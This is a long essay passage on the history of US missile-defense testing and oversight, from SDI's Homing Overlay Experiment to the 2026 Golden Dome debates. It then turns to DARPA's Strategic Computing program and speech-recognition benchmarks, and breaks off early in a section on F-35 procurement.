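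GAO, however, only compared Teller's and Wood's statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not try to determine who was right. This method would make Teller look reasonable if the whole laboratory was too hopeful. Fortney Stark, a member of Congress, sought a retraction, and The Scientist (1989) reported that GAO declined. Two Department of Energy investigators agreed that Teller and Wood had been optimistic, but the officials who received the two men's claims said they had not felt misled. One investigator added that the record would have been more complete if more of Woodruff's views had been in writing.

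The measurements were also in doubt. In 1986 GAO rejected a newspaper's report of a design flaw in the test instruments, but noted that Livermore's analysts questioned the accuracy of some data and that the laboratory had rearranged some equipment. In April 1985 Wood briefed the CIA's director using nuclear test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. The laboratory corrected the briefing that summer. The head of the X-ray laser program had also believed the results at the time of the briefing, so finding the error took more testing rather than better conduct among the physicists. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

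### The Homing Overlay Experiment

SDI also inherited a more practical idea called "hit-to-kill", in which an interceptor destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The Army ran the Homing Overlay Experiment to show that this was possible. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), by Spencer, Walter and colleagues, examined the experiment's four flights in 1983 and 1984. In each, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor was supposed to use an infrared sensor to find the target by its heat, then steer into it.

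The Army's first three hit-to-kill interceptors missed, but the fourth hit its target in June 1984. *The first 'hit-to-kill' kinetic energy interceptor missile*, by the Army's SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, calls this the first successful intercept of its kind. In the 1990s, allegations surfaced that the Army had faked the hit and that the deception had helped win support for SDI, on which the country had spent about $30 billion.

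The Pentagon had indeed prepared to fake a hit on the first two flights. An explosive charge on the target would have made a near miss look like a collision. The Pentagon wanted to mislead the Soviet Union about American defenses and influence arms control talks, and it never told Congress about the plan.

GAO nevertheless concluded that the 1984 hit was real. The Pentagon had dropped the deception plan before the third flight. Some of the deception hardware was still on the target, but it did not interfere with the interceptor. The test data showed that the interceptor destroyed the target by colliding with it, and that it had steered by its own infrared sensor rather than by the homing beacon critics suspected was on the target.

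The Army had, however, made the target easier to see. By most accounts it heated the mock warhead before launch and turned it side-on to the interceptor. Both steps help an infrared sensor, because the heat that an object radiates rises with its visible area A and with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T:

radiated heat ∝ A × T⁴

An object at 38°C gives off about 68% more heat than the same object at 0°C. Doubling the area that faces the sensor doubles the signal.

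GAO considered it reasonable to warm the target and present it side-on, because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work and mainly wanted to learn whether an interceptor could steer into a warhead at all. The flight showed that it could, which was a real achievement. But a Soviet warhead would not have arrived warmed and side-on. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about the enhancement, so members who heard that the interceptor had found and hit a warhead could not know how much help it had received.

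Overstatement continued to the end of SDI. In 1992 GAO reported that officials had exaggerated the results of several early interceptor flights. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) examined Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed swarm of small interceptors in orbit. The program's simulations showed that the swarm would provide the desired protection if engineers could build it and it worked as planned. Such simulations are useful early in a project, but these did not test whether the swarm would work as planned, which was what most people wanted to know. An earlier GAO report with the same main title, *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), found that nearly a decade of changing goals and designs had cost billions of dollars and left tremendous technical problems unsolved.

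### "Rush to failure"

After the Cold War the goal shrank from stopping a Soviet attack to stopping a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, but the schedule remained just as tight. By early 1998 the Army's shorter-range THAAD interceptor had missed its target in all four attempts, and the Pentagon asked a panel under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, to find out why missile defense programs were having so much trouble.

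The Welch panel blamed haste, which it called a "rush to failure". Programs were flying interceptors before engineers had tested the parts properly on the ground, so expensive flights failed for ordinary reasons such as poor workmanship, and engineers learned little about interception. Managers responded to each failure by trying to hold the schedule, which left even less time for ground tests.

THAAD's later history supports the diagnosis. The interceptor missed twice more before its first hit in 1999. The Army then redesigned it and did far more ground testing. After flights resumed in 2005, THAAD hit the target in every completed intercept test for more than a decade. The redesign also improved the interceptor, so the extra testing can't account for all of the improvement in results.

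Pressure to field the national system grew in 1998. In July, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. In August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. On December 11, 2002, an interceptor missed in a flight test because the part meant to hit the target never separated from its rocket. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would field its first interceptors in 2004.

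Rumsfeld, by then Secretary of Defense, had already cleared the way. In January 2002 he created the Missile Defense Agency and let it work outside much of the ordinary procurement system:

| Ordinary rule for a major weapon | Missile defense after January 2002 |
|---|---|
| Military leaders approve fixed performance requirements before full development | The agency could field whatever capability it had and improve it in stages |
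| The program sets a baseline for cost, schedule and performance, and tells Congress about serious cost growth | The duty began only if part of the system formally entered the ordinary acquisition process |
| Independent analysts estimate the full cost before full development | The same deferral applied |
| Operational testing comes before full-rate production | The agency could buy and install interceptors without ever making a full-rate production decision |

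The last exemption did the most damage to testing. The Pentagon's test office could still criticize the tests in its reports, but production did not have to wait for the office's opinion. Congress later required the agency to set and report baselines.

The exemptions had some justification, because nobody knew what performance to demand from an unprecedented system, and a fixed requirement might have locked in a bad guess. Rumsfeld also argued that the Pentagon would learn by deploying a system and improving it. Companies develop software in a similar way, but sending out a software fix costs less than pulling an interceptor from a silo in Alaska.

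### The record of the ground-based interceptors

The system, now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, went into service in 2004. Its interceptors stand in silos in Alaska and California. Each has a large rocket that carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle uses infrared sensors and small thrusters to steer into the warhead.

From October 1999 to December 2023, interceptors hit the target in 12 of 20 attempts. Some lists give 21 attempts because they include a 2007 test in which the target failed and the interceptor never launched.

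| Period | Hits / attempts | Conditions and notable results |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 5 / 8 | Prototype kill vehicles on substitute rockets; a beacon on the target helped guide the interceptor to the right area; simple balloon decoys |
| 2004–2005 | 0 / 2 | The interceptor failed to launch both times |
| 2006–2008 | 3 / 3 | First version of the kill vehicle installed in silos; in 2008 the target's decoys failed to deploy |
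| 2010 | 0 / 2 | A newer kill vehicle, already installed in silos |
| 2013 | 0 / 1 | The older kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket |
| 2014–2023 | 4 / 4 | First ICBM-range target in 2017; first use of two interceptors against one target in 2019; intermediate-range target in 2023 |

The 60% success rate averages over several interceptors and a wide range of conditions, so it is not a good estimate of how the current ones would perform. The four hits since 2014 are more relevant and encouraging. But by the formula for perfect runs, four hits in four attempts show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 47%. Even that figure is too favorable, because starting the count just after a miss makes the record look better.

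The early beacon was a sensible aid because the Pentagon had no suitable radar in the right part of the Pacific, and the kill vehicle still had to do the final homing itself. Crews also had some notice, since testers have to clear ships and aircraft from the area and arrange a target. These conditions are hard to avoid, but they left the crews' ability to respond to a surprise attack largely untested.

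Decoys are a deeper problem because a light balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead in space, where there is no air to slow it. The defender has to tell them apart by features such as their brightness and how they tumble. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the system, testers gave the software "reference data" predicting how each object would look at each point in its flight, and the software matched the sensor's readings to those predictions. In a real attack, the defender would have to base these predictions on intelligence about decoys that the enemy had good reason to hide or change.

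In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the contractor TRW, reported that a planned software enhancement could not extract the features it needed from various objects an enemy might deploy. According to GAO, TRW fired Schwartz the next month, and Schwartz sued, alleging that the company had falsely reported or hidden information. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), which reviewed a 1997 flight that tested a sensor without attempting a hit, noted that the missile defense program used fewer decoys in later tests.

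Engineers had good reason to start with simple tests, because software that distinguishes warheads from decoys is useless if the interceptor can't hit a lone warhead. The problem was fielding the system before running harder tests. A program can add decoys gradually while it is still developing a weapon. Once officials have declared the weapon operational, an enemy may learn from a test with difficult decoys which ones work.

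### Repairing interceptors already in their silos

The newer kill vehicle shows the problems concurrency causes in missile defense. The agency began installing it in 2008 because parts for the old version were becoming obsolete, but did not test it against a target until January 2010, when it missed. It missed again that December because vibration from its thrusters disturbed its guidance system. The agency stopped accepting new deliveries while engineers looked for a fix, and the newer version did not hit a target until June 2014.

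GAO estimated in 2013 that the cost of proving the newer interceptors worked and repairing those already built had risen from $236 million to about $1.2 billion. If the first two misses had come before the agency installed any of these interceptors, it would still have paid for the redesign and the extra flights, but it would not have had to retrofit finished interceptors or rely for years on weapons that had failed every flight test.

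The Pentagon then tried to replace the kill vehicle. It cancelled that project because of design problems in 2019, after spending about $1.2 billion, and started work on an entirely new interceptor.

Defenders of early fielding have a serious argument. Without the system, a single North Korean missile would have met no defense at all, and even a doubtful interceptor might save a city. Commanders could also fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 60% chance of hitting and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

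1 − (1 − 0.6)⁴ ≈ 97%

This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, but four interceptors with the same flaw may all fail for the same reason. If there were a 10% chance of a shared flaw that made all four miss, the chance of at least one hit would drop to about 88%, and firing more interceptors of the same design could never raise it above 90%. Testing can uncover such a flaw.

The value of deploying quickly depended on how soon the threat arrived. North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, nearly 13 years after the first interceptors went into their silos, and the agency could have finished many more tests in that time. Officials in 2002 did not know this, and it was reasonable for them to worry about an intelligence estimate that turned out to be too early. The estimate was a weaker reason to install the newer kill vehicle untested in 2008, because the older version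 was already in place and the Pentagon could have kept that limited defense while it tested the replacement.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defense, soon named Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

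The official schedule is now less ambitious. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon plans a first operational capability by the summer of 2028 and the finished system in 2035. The Pentagon has not published the design, so it is unclear how much a first capability would include.

General Michael Guetlein, who leads the program, defended it before a Senate subcommittee in April 2026, saying that the "foundational technology exists today" and that the greatest challenge was organizational, not technical (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). The Secretary of the Army had expressed much the same confidence in 1966.

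Guetlein has better evidence than officials had then. American systems have shot down many shorter-range missiles in recent wars, and the Missile Defense Agency has used combat data to field hundreds of software and other updates in two years. These interceptions are more convincing than staged demonstrations because the enemy chose the time and the targets. But they mostly involved regional defenses such as Patriot and THAAD, so they provide little evidence that a system could find an ICBM's warhead among decoys in space or fire interceptors from orbit.

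At the same hearing, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, called large and complex salvos "a very tough problem". Even a shield with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, would have only about a 37% chance of stopping all 100 warheads in a salvo.

Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary responsible for space policy, described Golden Dome's aim as defending against accidental, unauthorized, rogue, "decapitation" and coercive attacks, which might use only part of an enemy's arsenal. A defense that stopped most of a small attack could be worth having, and it might make a larger one harder to plan. Publicly promising a shield over the whole country can lead people to expect more than that.

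### What Golden Dome might cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion. The estimates cover different things, so neither disproves the other. CBO based its estimate on an illustrative design it created because the administration had not described its own. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) quotes CBO as saying the missing details made the real system's long-term cost "impossible to estimate".

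CBO's design had four layers, with several thousand satellites, a half-dozen radar and missile sites against ICBMs, and 35 regional sites against hypersonic and cruise missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CBO concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm it and get some missiles through. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that interceptors in orbit, the idea behind Brilliant Pebbles, accounted for more than half of the cost. They are expensive partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment, and constant coverage requires a great many.

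Guetlein replied that CBO had used outdated costs and a design that did not reflect current plans, but Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) noted that the program's defenders would not say in detail where they disagreed. Security may justify keeping the design secret, but the public then cannot tell whether the program has found a cheaper way to do the job or has planned to do less.

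At the April hearing, Senator Angus King compared the program's cost with that of defending Guam. The Army expects Guam's defense to cost about $3.5 billion, so $175 billion would pay for roughly 50 such defenses. Guetlein answered that Guam needs a self-contained defense, whereas a network can protect the whole country more efficiently, much as a museum guards its perimeter instead of each jewel. He may be right, but the saving depends on the network working, and the program has so far released very little evidence that it will.

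### Testing and oversight in late 2026

The first large tests, one of them in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, focused on software and new links between sensors and weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, wanted to "learn where failure is" and planned larger tests over the following year if Congress provided the money. Starting with software and data links is sensible because Golden Dome depends on many separate weapons sharing data quickly. Guetlein has said that the program will also use artificial intelligence to interpret sensor data and improve the calculations for aiming interceptors, which makes the software more important and harder to test.

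In November Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said that the command software had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop pointed out that details of the tests have been hard to get. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the announcement without knowing how many simulated missiles the software faced, what went wrong or what counted as a pass.

The 2028 deadline also comes before some important tests. Collins told senators that the new ground-based interceptor, which the agency considers its highest priority for defending the country against ICBMs, should first fly in 2029. Problems with its rocket motor had already forced a new schedule, and manufacturers were finding faults in the motor, the sensors and the unit that measures the interceptor's motion. The Welch panel wanted such faults found before flight. But with the first flight expected in 2029, any ground-based defense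 against ICBMs in 2028 will probably rely on the interceptors already in their silos.

The Missile Defense Agency now works under Guetlein's operational control. In written testimony to the House, Collins described the agency as Golden Dome's lead for engineering, integration and testing. The agency also buys some of the weapons. Combining these jobs helps engineers make different systems work together, and few organizations know as much about interceptor tests. But it also means the agency evaluates equipment it chose, while working for a director whose program has a deadline set by the president.

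Outside scrutiny therefore matters more than usual, but the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent test office in 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that GAO concluded the smaller office makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though GAO had not found a case of this.

Congress has also had trouble overseeing Golden Dome. In the report on the fiscal 2026 spending bill, lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had not given them the program's cost, schedule, performance measures or final design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. Most of the money had come through reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass spending without the minority's votes and outside the usual appropriations process. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon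 requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and $398 million through regular appropriations.

King called the arrangement a "slush fund". Berkowitz replied that it would speed up the president's initiative and give the program flexibility as technology changed. King said, correctly, that the same argument could be made for any major weapon program. The flexibility has had drawbacks as well as benefits, even for Golden Dome. Guetlein warned in August that uncertainty over the money was endangering the program, and by October, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that top senators were questioning both its effectiveness and its cost.

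In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a bill, summarized in its *Defense, 2027*, that would provide $9.4 billion in regular appropriations for Golden Dome work that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. The committee also asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law, which would restore one of the checks that Rumsfeld deferred in 2002. The proposal would not require the Pentagon to publish its test results or to finish testing the system before declaring it operational in 2028.

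## AI promises at DARPA and the shared tests used to check them

Golden Dome's managers expect artificial intelligence to help interpret sensor data. The Pentagon has funded AI research since the 1950s, often because researchers promised more than they could deliver. In the 1960s, two harsh reviews led funders to abandon whole lines of work. In the 1980s, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, handled speech recognition better by continuing to fund the research and having an outsider score the results.

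### Translation and speech recognition in the 1960s

By the mid-1960s, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying researchers for about a decade to make computers translate foreign languages. The field had attracted attention in 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. The organizers had picked sentences that suited those words and rules, and ordinary Russian was far harder to translate.

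In 1964 the three agencies had a committee review the work. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In its report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee accepted two reasons for funding such research. The research could be intellectually important to the agency's mission, or it could clearly promise early savings, much better performance or help with an operational need. Most of the money had gone to translation for the second reason, but the committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon.

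ALPAC wanted less money spent on short-term translation projects, but it still supported the study of language with computers. Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research, spread over four or five centers. He wrote that small experiments and "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive", so researchers needed to work with large dictionaries, grammars and collections of text. His proposal appeared at the front of the report because reviewers feared that, without it, the report might end support for the whole field.

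They were right to worry. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". According to Lehmann's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, some support continued, but the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to the field until 1985.

Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to an acoustics journal. Furui (古井, 2015) summarized his argument in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, which takes its title from the letter. Pierce argued that people hear much less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from memory. For example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a general speech recognizer would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and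 knowledge of the language. He also wrote that researchers were wasting money on a deception and had learned nothing basic or certain.

The letter helped stop speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Pierce had good reason to doubt the evidence, since a laboratory could choose its own speakers, words and way of counting mistakes. But without the research, nobody at Bell Labs could find out which methods worked.

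### What DARPA promised Congress

In 1983, DARPA made much larger promises in *Strategic Computing*, its plan for a program of the same name. The agency described a new generation of computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. It chose three military uses: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. It expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

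The program ran for about a decade and cost about $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA hired the two historians to write its account of the program but later withdrew their funding. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the people involved.

Roland and Shiman describe a disagreement between Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office. Kahn wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software and then see what they made possible. Cooper thought Congress would never approve so much money unless DARPA promised military products by specific dates. He also warned members of Congress about Japan's ambitious Fifth Generation computer project, although he had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind. He later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

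The plan that went to Congress had Cooper's products and dates in it. The driverless vehicle, for example, was supposed to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, steering by landmarks and avoiding obstacles. DARPA's own figures show how far the technology had to go:

| | Typical in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the reasoning software | about 2,000 | about 6,500 |
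| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Computer instructions per second, for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

The reasoning software was an "expert system", a program that imitates a specialist by applying many if-then rules. Nobody knew whether faster computers, even if engineers could build them, would let a machine interpret images from its camera.

Cooper had a serious argument for starting with products. To build a vehicle that can drive itself, specialists in vision, planning and computer design have to make their work fit together. DARPA also wanted to test the technology at a realistic scale, because methods that worked in small laboratory experiments might fail on larger problems, a risk similar to one ALPAC had warned about.

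The weakness was in the schedule, because engineers began building the vehicle while other researchers were still trying to invent the computers and software it needed. This resembles concurrency in weapons production. An earlier draft of the plan had acknowledged that success depended on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule. DARPA had already started the program by the time Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's best-known software, reviewed it with other Pentagon advisers in 1984. Brooks thought it "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable".

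### A vehicle built for its next demonstration

In August 1984, DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta the main contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), the company's account of its early work, said that Strategic Computing was meant both to advance the technology and to demonstrate it. Research and demonstrations soon competed for use of the same vehicle.

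Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, asked vision researchers how fast the technology could progress. He thought their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard. DARPA then added another public demonstration, to be held six months before the first one it had planned.

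That demonstration took place near Denver in May 1985. The vehicle, a windowless box on eight wheels, followed 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk. The rules allowed it to drive a quarter of the distance without its vision system, and it used vision for 870 meters. DARPA said the vehicle had gone 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

The engineers ran into problems outdoors that they had not seen in the laboratory. Their first road-following program had worked indoors, but on a real road it sometimes calculated that the pavement had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. The next program could handle hills but not curves. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud from other vehicles also caused trouble, and in the fall, low sun glinting off pebbles in the road interfered with the camera.

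A research team could have spent a year on any of these problems, but Martin Marietta had another demonstration every few months, so its engineers chose whatever would get the vehicle around the test track. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, including 60 over the whole course. That much practice makes success on the course likely, but that success is little evidence of how the vehicle would do on another road. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

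The demonstrations also kept the vehicle away from the researchers whose ideas it was supposed to test, because an experimental program might fail in front of reporters or take up weeks the engineers needed for rehearsal. Carnegie Mellon University therefore used DARPA money to build its own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second, which was fast enough for experiments but too slow to impress a television audience.

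Martin Marietta's vehicle improved but remained far short of the one in the 1983 plan. In the summer of 1987, a Hughes team used it for what Roland and Shiman describe as the first autonomous cross-country drive on a route the vehicle had planned from map data and its own sensors. That November, it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the road and steered around plastic trash cans. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) called the project the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving.

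The day after the November demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven", because they were looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the demonstrations and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed. Few researchers wanted it, and the Army had never shown much interest. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988 after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. Work on Navlab and its successors continued, and one of them later reached 62 miles an hour on a highway.

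### Tools for pilots, fleets and transport planners

The Pilot's Associate had a different problem with demonstrations. It was supposed to combine five expert systems that would monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, plan the mission, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. Two teams of companies built competing versions and paid half the cost, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the Air Force's next fighter.

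In March 1988 one team did poorly and the other, led by Lockheed, gave an excellent demonstration. Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the program, called Lockheed's demonstration "the pinnacle of the program". Soon afterward DARPA, under political pressure to deliver usable products, told the Air Force to stop experimenting and prepare the system for an existing aircraft. Lockheed's engineers switched to a more conservative design. Officials declared the final demonstration in 1992 an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

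The Navy got more for its money. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers installed a battle-management system in a room near the operations center and fed it the same data that the staff received. They kept the system isolated so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers used it and told the developers what to change.

The first part of the system, called FRESH, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Roland and Shiman do not report how often its answers were right, so the tenfold gain in speed is only part of an evaluation. Still, officers who knew the fleet could compare its answers with their own, which the audience at a road demonstration could not do.

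A companion system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The Navy found it useful even though it could not keep up with events. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it had no security clearances, so they had to test it on invented data and guess what the real data looked like.

The best-known success came from logistics. During the 1991 Gulf War, planners used a program called DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to work out how to move troops and equipment. People had always done this slowly and had to recalculate a lot whenever a ship or a date changed. DART had an easier task than the driverless vehicle because its inputs were lists of units, ships, aircraft and dates, and a planner could check whether a schedule was possible.

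Roland and Shiman write that DART's contribution to the war "is said to have" justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no calculation. Supporting that claim would require estimating what the deployment would have cost without DART. It is hard to dispute the more modest conclusion that military planners found AI software useful in a real war.

By then DARPA had given up on the larger promise. Congress and the White House had cut its budget sharply in 1986, and some participants blamed the cuts for the program's disappointing results. The cuts did hurt, because several projects never received the advanced computers they expected, but money alone would not have produced the missing ideas in computer vision. DARPA turned toward building faster computers for science, where it had made more progress, and stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after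 1988. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review when such a large program ends, but Congress did not require one for Strategic Computing.

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for large investments. He cut the office's AI and robotics budget from $47 million to less than $31 million in two years, but gave more money to speech recognition, where researchers were making progress on standard benchmark tests.

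### How the shared speech tests worked

The speech researchers used what is now called the common-task method. DARPA paid several teams to work on the same problem, and the National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) measured their performance. The teams planned an early round in the fall of 1986. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes the procedures, which used both recorded speech and "live talkers".

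A typical round began with a shared collection of recordings and written transcripts. In one early collection, Resource Management, people read questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Every team could use most of the recordings to develop its software, but the organizers held back the rest. At test time, the teams received new recordings without the transcripts, ran their software and sent in the words it recognized. NIST scored every team's output the same way, and the teams met to compare results and explain their methods.

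The usual score is the word error rate. If S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the speaker actually said, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If an officer says "do not fire on the northern ship" and the software produces "do fire on the northern ship", it has missed one word out of seven, an error rate of about 14%. To count the errors, the scoring program first has to line up the matching words in the two sentences. If it compared words by position instead, it would count six errors rather than one. *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, by NIST researchers Fisher and Fiscus, called this alignment a "keystone step" because every other measure depends on it.

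By 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy, according to Roland and Shiman. This was a big advance on the 250 words it could handle in early 1986. It was also less useful than it sounds. If errors strike words independently, the chance of getting a 20-word order completely right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Later tests used harder speech. *Switchboard*, a collection of recorded telephone conversations that DARPA sponsored, was difficult because people interrupt themselves, mumble and leave sentences unfinished. IBM's reported results on English telephone conversations show how much the technology improved:

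| Year | IBM's word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | about 43% |
| 2004 | about 15% |
| 2015 | about 8% |
| 2017 | about 5.5% |

The test recordings were not identical throughout, so small differences between these figures mean little, but a fall from 43% to 5.5% is far too large to be explained by differences in the recordings. DARPA's competitions were only one cause of the improvement. Computers also became much faster, researchers had far more recorded speech to learn from, and companies eventually spent more than the government.

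### Why exaggeration became harder

*Emerging trends* is a tribute to Charles Wayne, who championed these evaluations at DARPA. It calls the approach "glamour-and-deceit-proof", an allusion to Pierce's complaint about how researchers sold their work. A team could still make grand predictions, but it could no longer choose the easiest speakers or leave out the recordings its software got wrong. Its funder could also see how competitors had done on the same recordings.

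The shared tests gave every speech researcher the same recordings and the same scoring, so nobody had to decide whether a researcher was dishonest or merely hopeful. This was an advantage over the Bradley tests, in which critics and the Army argued about where to aim each shot. Speech researchers could argue about the rules before a test, but once they agreed on them, the scoring was automatic.

Speech tests can also measure performance over thousands of words. If a system makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 words, its measured error rate is 5%, and the usual 95% margin is roughly 0.4 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because errors cluster around particular speakers, but even a rough measurement from thousands of words provides far more information than five missile shots can. Rerunning the software costs almost nothing, so a team that scores badly can find its mistakes and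 try again next year. A program manager who has invited Congress to watch a vehicle drive may not get another chance if it fails.

Regular tests also gave DARPA a reason to keep funding work that was improving but not yet useful. An error rate of 43% would have been far too high for a product demonstration, but it was fine as a starting point for measuring progress.

### When a good score misleads

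Teams can learn to do well on a test without getting equally better at the job. They may do this innocently, by keeping whatever changes raise their score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of its software on the same 10,000 words. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best one will look about 0.4 percentage points better than it really is. Testing each round on new recordings the teams haven't seen removes much of this advantage.

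Testing on new recordings does not help if they are all unrealistic in the same way. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that speech recognizers did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet places, but that even a little noise or a change in vocabulary could make them much worse. Combat involves plenty of both, so a low error rate on questions read aloud in an office would have been poor evidence that a fighter crew could rely on the software.

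The organizers knew this and made the tests harder over time. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart of the tests from 1988 to 2003, shows the tasks expanding from read speech to spontaneous speech, conversations, news broadcasts, noisy recordings and foreign languages. For a later series of tests on searching spoken recordings, NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach* describes a policy of starting with a realistic but "doable" task and making it more realistic and difficult each year.

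The score can hide the errors that matter most to a user, because missing the "not" in "do not fire" counts as much as missing the "the" in "the northern ship". A military buyer would need to know how often the software got words wrong where a mistake could be dangerous, how it behaved when its confidence was low, and whether a tired operator would notice the mistake. Finding out requires operational testing with real crews.

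Speech recognition was also unusually easy to score, because people can generally agree on which words a speaker said. Plans for a naval battle can't be scored against an answer key, because two experienced admirals may prefer different plans, the enemy will react to either one, and a plan that fails may still have been the best available. Military AI still has few good benchmarks for such decisions. The officers at Pearl Harbor dealt with this by running the software alongside their own work for months, which took longer than automatic scoring and depended on their judgment.

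## The F-35: buying aircraft before testing was finished

Testing a new fighter takes thousands of flights over many years, whereas speech researchers could rerun a test at almost no cost. In the 2000s, the Pentagon expected computer simulation to replace much of that flying. Partly for that reason, it began buying the F-35, its most expensive weapon, when flight testing had barely started.

The F-35, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, is a single-seat stealth aircraft. In October 2001, Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop it. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B can land vertically, and the Navy's F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. The original plan called for full-rate production in 2012, but the Pentagon did not approve it until March 2024.

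### The case for buying early

Lockheed's workers were supposed to go straight from building test aircraft to building aircraft for the services. The reasoning, as FlightGlobal described it in 2011, was that aircraft would cost less if the factory never stopped and built more each year, because its workers would gain practice. This part of the plan partly worked. The first Air Force production jet, delivered in May 2011, took about 149,000 hours of labor at Lockheed's plant, and one delivered in December 2012 took about 94,000.

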